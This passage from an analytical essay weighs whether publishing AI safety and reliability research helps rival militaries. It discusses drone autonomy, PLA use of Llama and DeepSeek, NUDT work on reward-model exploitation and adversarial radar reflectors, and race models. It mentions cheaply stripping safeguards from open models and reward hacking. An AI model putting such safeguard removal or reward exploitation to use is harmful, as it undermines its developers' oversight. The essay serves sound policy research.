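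Terminal guidance has made drones much more likely to hit their targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from nearly seven. For a Ukrainian brigade, a drone that fails a quarter of the time is far better than the manually flown one it replaces, even though it might never pass a peacetime trial.

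Bondar's figures cover missed targets, which mostly cost the army a cheap drone, but not attacks on the wrong target. This matters for the argument about publication because an army may tolerate misses and still hold back a weapon that kills its own soldiers. Having the operator pick the target is one way to use a perception model despite its mistakes.

Ukraine and Russia have both gone a little further. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in its June 2025 raid on Russian air bases used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. Russia's V2U drone may be able to choose targets by itself, though accounts differ. These cases suggest that armies at war try out autonomy in small numbers before it is dependable.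 It is harder to say whether they would use far more of it if it worked better. Of the more than one million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024, about 10,000 were AI-enhanced.

Soldiers do reject unreliable equipment. Early in the war in Ukraine, American companies sent the country small drones that often got lost or lost their radio link under Russian jamming. Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, one of those companies, admitted to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that its drones had not been very successful at the front. Ukrainian units turned to cheaper drones, many built from Chinese parts. Unreliability kept the American drones out of use, but only because soldiers had a better alternative.

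### Chips, data, jamming and the wish for control

Reliability research can help a rival field a weapon only if the other obstacles have been removed. An army whose drones misidentify tractors will not field them after reading a paper on misidentification if it also lacks suitable processors. The same paper would enable an army that already had everything else to field its drones.

The need for chips looks like a weak obstacle to running small models on board weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the computer in Russia's V2U drone used a processor made by the American company Nvidia and obtained despite sanctions. Export controls affect large language models much more, because training and running them for thousands of officers takes many advanced chips.

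Battlefield images for training a model are harder to get, though Ukraine has an unusually large supply. The developer of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in 2024 that it had collected two million hours of footage. Russia has the same opportunity to collect footage. The shortage is probably more serious for China, which is at peace.

Jamming makes autonomy more attractive, because a drone that needs no radio link has no link to jam. But armies also have a simpler solution. Since 2024, both Russia and Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the operator's commands and can't be jammed by radio. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but the drone needs no AI and a person controls it throughout the flight. When an army uses one of these drones, it forgoes autonomy because it has a cheaper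 way to do the job.

Cost also holds autonomous weapons back. Small attack drones often cost only a few hundred dollars, so even a modest computer and a good thermal camera can add a lot to the price. An army will pay for this hardware only if the extra hits justify the expense. Reliability research does help adoption here, because a higher hit rate makes the hardware better value.

Commanders' wish for control is the restraint on autonomous weapons most closely tied to reliability, since people are more willing to delegate to something they can predict. But that wish also comes from law, politics and the fear of being blamed, which a reliable weapon wouldn't remove.

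Unreliability does seem to hold some weapons back, but mostly in peacetime and where the owner has a decent alternative. During a war, it tends to make militaries restrict what a weapon may do, for example by requiring a person to pick the target. The first premise of the argument is therefore partly true, and it applies best to an army that is at peace, well equipped and worried about its own mistakes. That description fits the United States and perhaps China better than it fits Russia.

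### Whether rivals are careless

The argument also assumes that the rival state is careless, which is not obviously true of China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports his work, that China has a "remarkable" safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world on measures of safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration pointed to China as a model when it was helping India make flying safer.

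Ding's early interviews suggest that China's airlines developed rigorous reporting of mistakes without the free press and independent civil society that expose dangerous practices elsewhere. Many people expect the lack of these institutions to make China less safe. American aviation became safer partly by protecting pilots and technicians who report mistakes. In China, people were afraid to report anything, so the authorities made the punishment for staying silent worse.

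International industry associations also helped. A crash hurts every airline, so the associations have a strong reason to improve their weakest members. They compare safety records in private, where a company can admit to problems without public embarrassment. Ding found something similar in nuclear power, whose operators founded a world association after the Chernobyl disaster.

Much of this would not carry over to weapons. The world's armies have no association that compares accident records in confidence, and they have no customers who can switch to a safer competitor. The PLA's own record, as far as it is known, also looks worse than that of Chinese aviation. In 2003 an accident killed all 70 people aboard a Chinese submarine. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that, according to American intelligence, corruption in the PLA's Rocket Force had left some missiles filled with water instead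 of fuel, and some silos with lids that didn't open properly. If that is right, officers had hidden serious faults from their superiors, which is the kind of silence that Chinese aviation had to overcome. But the claim comes from a rival government, and outsiders can't check it.

The evidence of carelessness is stronger for Russia. Its air force fits old bombs with wings and guidance kits so that aircraft can release them from a safe distance, and the kits often fail. The *Washington Post* obtained a Russian document listing 38 such bombs that fell on Russia's own Belgorod region in the year to April 2024, most of them without exploding. Russia kept using them in large numbers. A government that accepts that risk to its own towns would hold back an autonomous drone only if the drone were very erratic.

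American forces also have lapses. In 2017 two US Navy destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships within ten weeks of each other, and 17 sailors died. Congressional auditors found that more than a third of the training certifications for the Navy's cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired by June 2017. The Navy published its investigations of both collisions, which is partly why outsiders know much more about its failures than about the PLA's.

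## Whether militaries use published safety research

The second premise of the argument against publishing is that a rival's engineers use published safety research and would work more slowly without it. Nearly all the public evidence concerns China. The PLA posts some purchasing requests online and its universities publish in ordinary scientific journals, whereas Russia reveals much less. In the best-documented cases, Chinese military researchers adopted finished AI models, so they benefited mainly from other people's work on capabilities. They also used safety methods in their papers, but there is little evidence of those methods elsewhere.

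### Llama and DeepSeek in the PLA

In 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a language model for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) that some of them worked under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers built ChatBIT by further training a version of Llama, whose weights Meta had released, on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms forbid military use, but the company has few ways to enforce them once people have downloaded the model. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned how much the researchers could achieve with so little data.

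*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT outscored Vicuna-13B, an American academic model also built from Llama, on measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model can do well on these measures and still get a fact wrong. The researchers didn't say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service.

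ChatBIT probably inherited no alignment work from Meta. Pomfret and Pang call the starting model Llama 2, but they give its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama without RLHF training. Defense Llama is a close American counterpart. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), Scale AI also built it on a Llama model and trained it on texts including military doctrine and international humanitarian law.

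Other Chinese projects did borrow alignment methods. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Cheung reports that the combined system raised simulation scores by about 25 to 31 percent, but this figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from DPO. Cheung also describes Chinese work that used RLHF to make language models behave more realistically in simulated military exercises.

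By 2025 the PLA was asking for Chinese models instead. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters review in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. It also reports that in February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek that can drive itself on combat-support missions.

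Some of this use went beyond the laboratory. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a newspaper report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles by March 2025. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), congressional investigators found a July 2026 notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, and a January notice for servers able to run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. They did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

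An army that adopts a DeepSeek model gets the benefit of whatever alignment training the company has already done, so its engineers do not need to read safety papers. They can also undo the parts of that training they dislike. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But the company's training has not made its models reliable enough for every military task. Cheung and Lau cite Chinese military experts who found that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

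Chinese military researchers have also borrowed from American models whose weights are secret. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers had trained domestic systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models, a technique called distillation. Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* describes a PLA unit that had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries that could run entirely inside military networks. Distillation may copy some useful habits that alignment training produced, such as following a required format. But it requires access to a product, and withholding a paper would not prevent it.

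### Safety methods at a PLA university

More direct evidence comes from researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, who have published work on RLHF, adversarial training and a method for explaining a network's decisions.

The RLHF paper addresses a common fault in the method. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model that trains against it for too long learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and its answers get worse while its scores keep rising. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models and deducted points from answers on which the models disagreed. For example, if three reward models score one answer 8, 8 and 8, and another 12, 8 and 4, both answers average 8, but the second might lose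 about 3 points because its scores vary.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot conversations. For the conversations, they trained Meta's Llama 2 on a set of human ratings that Anthropic had published. They report that the penalty reduced the exploitation of errors and improved the answers, as judged by another reward model that stood in for human raters. The same improvement would help a staff officer, because one symptom of the fault is invented information that makes a model sound expert. But the experiments included no military task, and nothing in them indicates that the PLA has used the method.

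The adversarial training paper is much closer to a weapon. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. A radar assembles these images from echoes and can collect them at night or through cloud. The data were American radar images of ten types of vehicle, including a bulldozer but mostly Soviet-designed military vehicles such as the T-72 tank. The researchers simulated the echoes of small reflectors that an enemy might attach to a vehicle, and searched for the positions that best fooled the network.

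A single false reflector cut the network's accuracy from 98.1 percent to 39.6 percent. After the researchers trained it on images with such reflectors, it identified 80.8 percent of the vehicles correctly. With three reflectors, the same training raised accuracy from 8.1 percent to 46.3 percent. The training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

Standard adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues had tested on photographs in 2017, gave good protection against small changes spread over the whole image but left accuracy against a single reflector at 39.3 percent, slightly worse than with no defence. NUDT's own version had the opposite weakness and made the network easier to fool with those small changes. The published method therefore gave the Chinese researchers the principle of training on the worst deceptions they could find, but to make it work they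 also needed to know how radar waves bounce off metal. They tested the defence only on this benchmark, with simulated reflectors.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the explanation method to the same collection of radar images to test whether networks that recognised vehicles relied on the vehicles themselves. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background, and replaced these regions with faint noise in every possible combination. They used the changes in the network's score to calculate each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides credit among cooperating players. Their version of the measure came from researchers at Google.

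Li and colleagues tested eight networks, which identified between 93 and 98 percent of vehicles correctly, but the background accounted for between 27 and 50 percent of what the networks relied on. The most accurate network relied on it most. It had partly learned which patch of grass went with which vehicle, and might do much worse elsewhere. Evening out the brightness of the background reduced the problem, but the larger networks still picked up the background's texture. Li and colleagues thus diagnosed the problem and partly fixed it, again on a benchmark. They left open whether such networks could ever recognise targets robustly.

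Both NUDT radar studies depended on images that Sandia, an American national laboratory, collected in the 1990s. This supports the view of Simmons-Edler and colleagues that military data matters more than published methods. NUDT's work is also available to the PLA's rivals. Li and colleagues released their code, so an American weapons engineer could use it to look for the same fault in an American system.

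### From a citation to a weapon

These papers show that PLA researchers read foreign safety research and can build on it, but not that any weapon works better as a result. Academics at a military university, like academics elsewhere, need publications for their careers and can choose a topic because it is fashionable or because good data is free.

The American paper *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) cites both US Army doctrine and the 2017 backflip experiment by Christiano and colleagues. The idea behind RLHF had therefore reached people thinking about military command, but the citation does not show whether the Army built anything with it.

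Getting from a benchmark to a weapon also takes further research. Adversarial training often needs larger networks, which run more slowly on a small processor. *ARMOR* (March 2026), published more than three years after the NUDT paper, noted that most work on robust radar recognition had done little to address efficiency. It proposed a way to fit robust networks to limited hardware. Military laboratories may have solved this problem earlier in secret.

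Procurement documents show what an army wants, which is better evidence of use than a citation but still far from proof. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets, and companies often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system, but the collection contained no classified documents, where one would expect to find such a request. Patents have similar limits. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products it found, or whether anyone had fulfilled a 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs.

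Because the PLA keeps its fielded systems secret, the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that none exists. A captured weapon would be more informative. Ukrainian investigators identified the V2U's processor, and examining a drone's software could in principle reveal which published models or training methods its makers had used. Even then, investigators would not know whether the makers could have built the drone without them.

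States in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", which can apply a method but not discover it, have received much less attention than China. Pakistan may be one of these states.

### Where Chinese alignment methods come from

Leading Chinese developers credit foreign research for some of their alignment methods. In its 2023 technical report on Qwen, Alibaba describes training the model with RLHF and cites the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and later work from OpenAI. DeepSeek trained its first general chat models with DPO, which Stanford researchers had published in May 2023. DeepSeek says in its December 2024 report on V3 that it used constitutional AI, which came from Anthropic.

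The PLA's interest in DeepSeek therefore connects American safety research indirectly to the Chinese military. Anthropic published a method, DeepSeek used it in a commercial product, and Chinese military experts then studied versions of that product for use in war. This is the best evidence for the second premise, but it does not show that DeepSeek would have built a worse model without the published research.

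American developers also adopt Chinese methods. In February 2024 DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation, a way to carry out the reinforcement learning step with less computing power, and the Allen Institute for AI is among the American developers that adopted it. Some methods are hard to assign to either country. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing invented residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper networks. Li and colleagues tested two residual networks on the American radar images.

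Many Chinese and American researchers also work together. Bucknall and colleagues report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and has remained the largest since. A large majority of the research still involved only American authors. The count includes a paper once for each foreign country among its authors, and it does not separate civilian universities from military ones.

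Co-authors also share tacit knowledge, so a rule against publishing would have to restrict collaboration too. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters in 2024 that the best Chinese and American scientists collaborated too much for China to be excluded from new developments.

### How soon others find the same method

If a rival would soon have found a method independently, publishing it gives the rival only a head start. In the RLHF work at NUDT, for example, Zhai and colleagues describe two other papers from 2023 as concurrent work on the same idea. OpenAI researchers had published detailed measurements of the fault in October 2022, and several groups thought of the same remedy within about 14 months. If one of those groups had kept its result secret, the others would still have published theirs.

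Other dated examples show how long it took a second group to match or adopt something new:

| Advance | First group | Second group | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full weights withheld at first | OpenAI, February 2019 | Two students at Brown University, August 2019 | 6 months |
| DPO, published in full | Stanford, May 2023 | DeepSeek's chat models, January 2024 | 7 months |
| Training a model to reason at length, method largely secret | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
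| Building complete cyber exploits, model withheld from general release | Mythos Preview, an American model, 2026 | An open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, 2026 | About 5 months |

The last comparison comes from the House Homeland Security Committee, which cites an American AI developer's assessment of Zhipu's model. Judging by these examples, a strong group needs roughly half a year to catch up, and secrecy made no visible difference. DeepSeek matched o1 within four months even though OpenAI had revealed little about how it worked, while DPO, which was described in a public paper, took seven months to appear in DeepSeek's models.

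The estimate is rough, and several things could make it too low. Three of the four examples are capabilities, not safety methods. They were also famous, so many people were trying to match them. A method that nobody reproduced would not appear in such a list. The second group also often had help. OpenAI had published much of what the Brown students needed, and American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of catching up partly through distillation.

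Methods take longer to reach military papers. DeepSeek reported using Constitutional AI two years after it was published, and Peng and colleagues adapted standard adversarial training to radar about five years after it appeared. The aircraft maker's paper on radar jamming appeared 17 months after DPO. But Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, estimates that Chinese academic and military journals publish results one to two years after the work is done, so the aircraft maker's engineers may have started using DPO within a few months of its publication.

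Chinese companies would also have worked on reliability without any foreign papers, because customers won't buy chatbots that ignore instructions or self-driving cars that fail to detect a lorry. China's censorship rules give chatbot companies another reason to control what their models say. Most of the methods that make a command model more useful to an officer also make a model more useful to an office worker, so American secrecy would probably delay those methods least.

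Armies need radar that can tell a disguised tank from a bulldozer, though few civilian customers do, and the PLA already has its own researchers working on the problem. There is less demand, from either armies or civilians, for a detector that makes a drone hold its fire when it sees something unfamiliar, or for a rule that makes it break off an attack when it loses contact. If foreign researchers kept such methods secret, a careless military might go without them for years, and its drones would be more likely to attack by mistake.

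## Whether safer weapons mean less danger

If a military responded to safer weapons by fielding more of them or sending them somewhere more dangerous, it could cancel the benefit of the safety method. Economists have studied this effect, known as risk compensation, mainly in drivers.

### Drivers in safer cars

*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes a version of this idea from the late 1930s, which held that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer. Drivers would soon learn that they could stop in a shorter distance and would leave themselves less room.

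In the 1960s the United States began to require seat belts and other safety features in new cars. Sam Peltzman, an economist, found evidence in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers had taken somewhat more risks since then. He reasoned that the rules had made crashes less dangerous for drivers, so they took less care to avoid them. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside cars, such as pedestrians, offset the lives saved inside them. Robertson pointed to other studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Those studies alone cannot show whether the rules reduced total deaths, because pedestrians can face more danger even as drivers become safer.

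Several later tests found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) detected some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. A 2003 study of US seat-belt laws by the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully.

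The question is still open. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting. But those tests used death totals for whole countries or states, which don't show how individuals drove.

Competition may strengthen the effect. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One, where a driver who uses a safer car to go faster can win a race. It estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. An army competing with a rival may resemble a racing driver more than a commuter. Unlike either of them, it can also put thousands more machines into service.

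### Fleet size and accident rate

A simple model shows how large that response would have to be. Let n be the number of weapons a military fields, and p the chance that any one of them has a serious accident in a given year. The expected number of serious accidents a year is then

n × p.

Suppose a military has 1,000 armed drones, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, so it can expect 50 accidents a year. If a published method cuts that chance to 2 percent and the fleet stays the same size, the expected number falls to 20. The fleet would have to grow to 2,500 drones for it to return to 50.

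To describe the response more generally, suppose that the fleet grows in proportion to p to the power of −e:

n = k × p^(−e).

Here k is a constant, and e measures how strongly the size of the fleet responds to a change in safety. Multiplying both sides by p gives

expected accidents = k × p^(1−e).

When e is below 1, accidents fall as p falls. When e is exactly 1, p drops out of the formula and the number of accidents stays the same. When e is above 1, the exponent is negative, so making each weapon safer leads to more accidents. For the invented fleet, the results are:

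| Value of e | Drones after the improvement | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 0.5 | about 1,580 | about 32 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 1.5 | about 3,950 | about 79 |

The value of e for real weapons is unknown. The Formula One estimate corresponds to an e of roughly 1, and Crandall and Graham's findings correspond to an e well below 1, but neither transfers easily to an army. A military that already buys every drone its budget and factories allow can hardly respond, so its e would be close to zero. But e could be much higher where unreliability was the main obstacle to a large fleet.

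The model also leaves out how a military uses each weapon. A drone with a 2 percent chance of an accident on a quiet coast may have a far higher chance at a disputed border where the enemy is jamming its signals. American officials similarly feared that nuclear locks might lead the Soviet Union or Pakistan to keep weapons at a higher state of alert. Accidents also differ in severity. If an army trusts its drones enough to give them larger warheads, it may have fewer accidents but worse ones.

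Drones that run the same software share its faults. Their accidents may therefore come in clusters, with none for a long time and then dozens in one day, even though the expected number over many years doesn't change. A government whose drones had fired on a neighbour dozens of times in a day would find it hard to convince anyone that they had malfunctioned.

### Cautious and careless states

A military might refuse to field a weapon until the accident rate falls below some limit and then buy it in bulk, rather than adjust its fleet gradually. Suppose two states would each field 1,000 drones once they considered them safe enough. The cautious state requires an accident rate below 3 percent, while the careless one accepts up to 10 percent.

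At an accident rate of 5 percent a year, the cautious state fields no drones and has no accidents, while the careless state fields 1,000 drones and expects 50 accidents a year. After the published method cuts the rate to 2 percent, both states field 1,000 drones and expect 20 accidents each. Publication therefore adds 20 accidents a year in the cautious state and prevents 30 in the careless one.

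The worry that safety research will cause more accidents thus applies more to cautious adversaries than to careless ones. This weakens the argument against publishing, which is mainly about careless states. A state that tolerates a high accident rate has probably fielded the weapon already, so a safety method would mostly improve its existing drones. Its accidents would rise only if the improvement also led it to more than double its fleet.

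The size of the improvement matters too. Cutting the accident rate from 5 percent to 3.5 percent would leave the cautious state's decision unchanged and spare the careless state 15 accidents a year. Cutting it to 0.1 percent would leave each state with about one accident a year. The most troublesome improvements bring the accident rate just below a cautious state's limit.

The same state can be cautious in peacetime and careless in war. If it raised its limit from 3 percent to 10 percent when fighting began, the published method would add accidents before the war and prevent them during it. The effect also depends on what the new drones replace. If the cautious state had used 1,000 remotely controlled drones with an accident rate of 2.5 percent, replacing those with the new ones would cut its accidents from 25 to 20.

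### A stronger military in both cases

Suppose the method in the example also raises the share of attacks that hit the intended target from 60 percent to 80 percent. If the careless state sends all its drones to attack, it can now expect 800 hits instead of 600. The cautious state, which previously had no drones, can also expect 800. Both states become stronger, and the cautious state gains more.

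When the rival is cautious, the publishing country does worse on both counts in this example, since there are more accidents and the rival is stronger. When the rival is careless, the country has to weigh 30 fewer accidents a year against 200 more hits in an attack by the whole fleet. Let a be the harm it expects from one accident, and b the yearly harm it expects from the rival's ability to make one more hit. Publication then does more good than harm if

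30 × a > 200 × b,

which means that a must be more than about 6.7 times b.

Reasonable people could differ widely on how much weight to give to preventing accidents and how much to give to the danger of more accurate attacks. A country already at war with the careless state would give accuracy a lot of weight, because that state would use the improvement against it at once. A country at peace might give accuracy little weight, since the attack may never come, and accidents a lot, since an accident could start the war. A method that only makes drones hold their fire could reduce both accidents and hits, in which case both considerations would favour publication.

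### When both rivals become safer

Counting one state's weapons leaves out how rivals respond to each other. Game theorists have modeled technology races to study these responses, but few of their models include safety knowledge that both sides can use.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, comes closest to addressing the question about publication. It models two states competing to be first to gain an advantage from a dangerous new technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and, in every period, some chance of reaching the next. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states and is the worst outcome for either. "Enmity" is the paper's term for how bad it is to lose the race, compared with a disaster.

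In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, both states can hold back at first, and will use only the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version immediately. Safety research that cut the chance from 22 percent to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Below 17 percent, further safety improvements do reduce the danger, because both states are already using the most powerful version they have.

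As in the example of the cautious and careless states, safety research backfires when it persuades states to deploy technology they had been holding back. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the danger between bitter rivals than between states with less to lose, because bitter rivals are willing to deploy riskier technology.

In the same model, helping a laggard catch up can either reduce or increase the danger. If enmity is high, a laggard whose technology gives it a real chance of winning may gamble on a version it barely understands. Catching up would let it achieve the same performance more safely. But a laggard with no realistic chance would have stayed out of the race, and helping it could draw it in.

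Stafford and colleagues apply this to sharing safety research with rival powers, using autonomous weapons as an example. They suggest that it would sometimes be better to delay sharing until the research can reduce the danger substantially, because a partial improvement might persuade governments that a weapon is safe enough when it is not. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful weapon safer, so that states choose it instead. Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that sharing is always harmful. Their advice to wait is hard to follow in practice, because large improvements usually build on small ones that other people have published.

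Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model of the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT), in which every developer learns of the same safety breakthrough. Developers can use it to make their systems safer, or to build more powerful systems at the same risk as before. The breakthrough helps most when developers care little about safety, because they are already building the most powerful systems they can. It could in principle leave the world in more danger, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely because it requires restrictive assumptions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also worked on this model, so its agreement with theirs is not independent confirmation.

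*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two firms choose how quickly to advance, while safety research progresses at a steady rate that neither controls. Both are in danger whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to sustain a safe pace, partly because they give up less growth by keeping level with it. But even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race, since each firm may race if it expects the other to.

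The models differ partly because they describe different kinds of competition. Stafford and colleagues assume that somebody eventually wins, which gives each state a reason to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and can slow down or speed up in response to each other. Autonomous drones seem closer to the second description, since an army can field a few and improve them over time, and no single drone is likely to settle a rivalry. But the firms in that model can see each other's progress, while armed forces routinely hide new capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide theirs for a while.

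### Races without shared safety research

The best-known model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), does not include safety research that everyone can use. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster.

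Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the solution for teams that know one another's capabilities. The winner's safety level is

its lead in capability ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If the lead were 0.4, the chance would be 50 percent. Adding more teams or more enmity can increase the danger, and so, according to *Racing to the precipice*, can giving teams more information about one another.

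The model does offer a hint about shared research. One of its parameters, μ, is the highest capability a team can have, on a scale that depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If published research made safety easier for everyone, μ would rise. As long as μ is smaller than the enmity, the average chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (enmity × (number of teams + 1)).

With two teams and enmity at 1, raising μ from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the chance of disaster from about 87 percent to 73 percent. Easier safety therefore reduces the danger in this case, although Armstrong and colleagues did not design the model to test this.

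*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the state with the higher score usually wins but not always. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety does more to help a state win. Unless a race is very decisive, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. States that discover a large gap compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut safety drastically.

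In this paper, "safety sharing" means that the loser's safety choices also affect the chance of disaster, not that states exchange safety knowledge. The results about information are still somewhat relevant to publication, because a published paper reveals something about what its authors can do. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States quickly built up its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might prevent such mistakes, though a university paper on robustness reveals little about how many drones an army has.

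Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the price of computing power affects safety when developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. If two developers are identical, a higher price improves safety only when performance would otherwise outpace safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up. But a subsidy to a developer that is only slightly more careful than its competitors can increase the danger. These results are more relevant to export controls on chips than to the publication of safety methods.

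One model does include publication, but only of findings that make AI more capable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers AI companies that publish every such finding immediately. None can then get ahead of the others, so they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's illustrative figures, three competing companies pass through a dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, whereas a common rule would extend it to 69 months. The comparison holds safety effort fixed, so it doesn't show what sharing safety methods would do. Gan also notes that real publication comes with delays and lets foreign rivals read the findings.

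*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another draft, considers conditional sharing. The leader gives the laggard some of its technology, and the laggard agrees not to compete for the most dangerous kind. The laggard can go back to racing if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to continue. When the stakes are high, the bargain may work only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. The paper does not model investment in safety, but it suggests a drawback of open publication that the other models leave out. If safety methods are already public, a government cannot offer them to a rival in return for restraint.

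### An experiment with an imaginary AI race

Modelers assume that people calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar situation. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but increased the chance of a setback at the end. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

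The player who had moved furthest won a prize, and tied players split it. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that differed between groups. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

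The results supported none of the main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected a separate test of people's willingness to take risks to predict their choices, and it did not. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, seemed to choose Unsafe more often, but the main statistical analysis found no significant effect there either.

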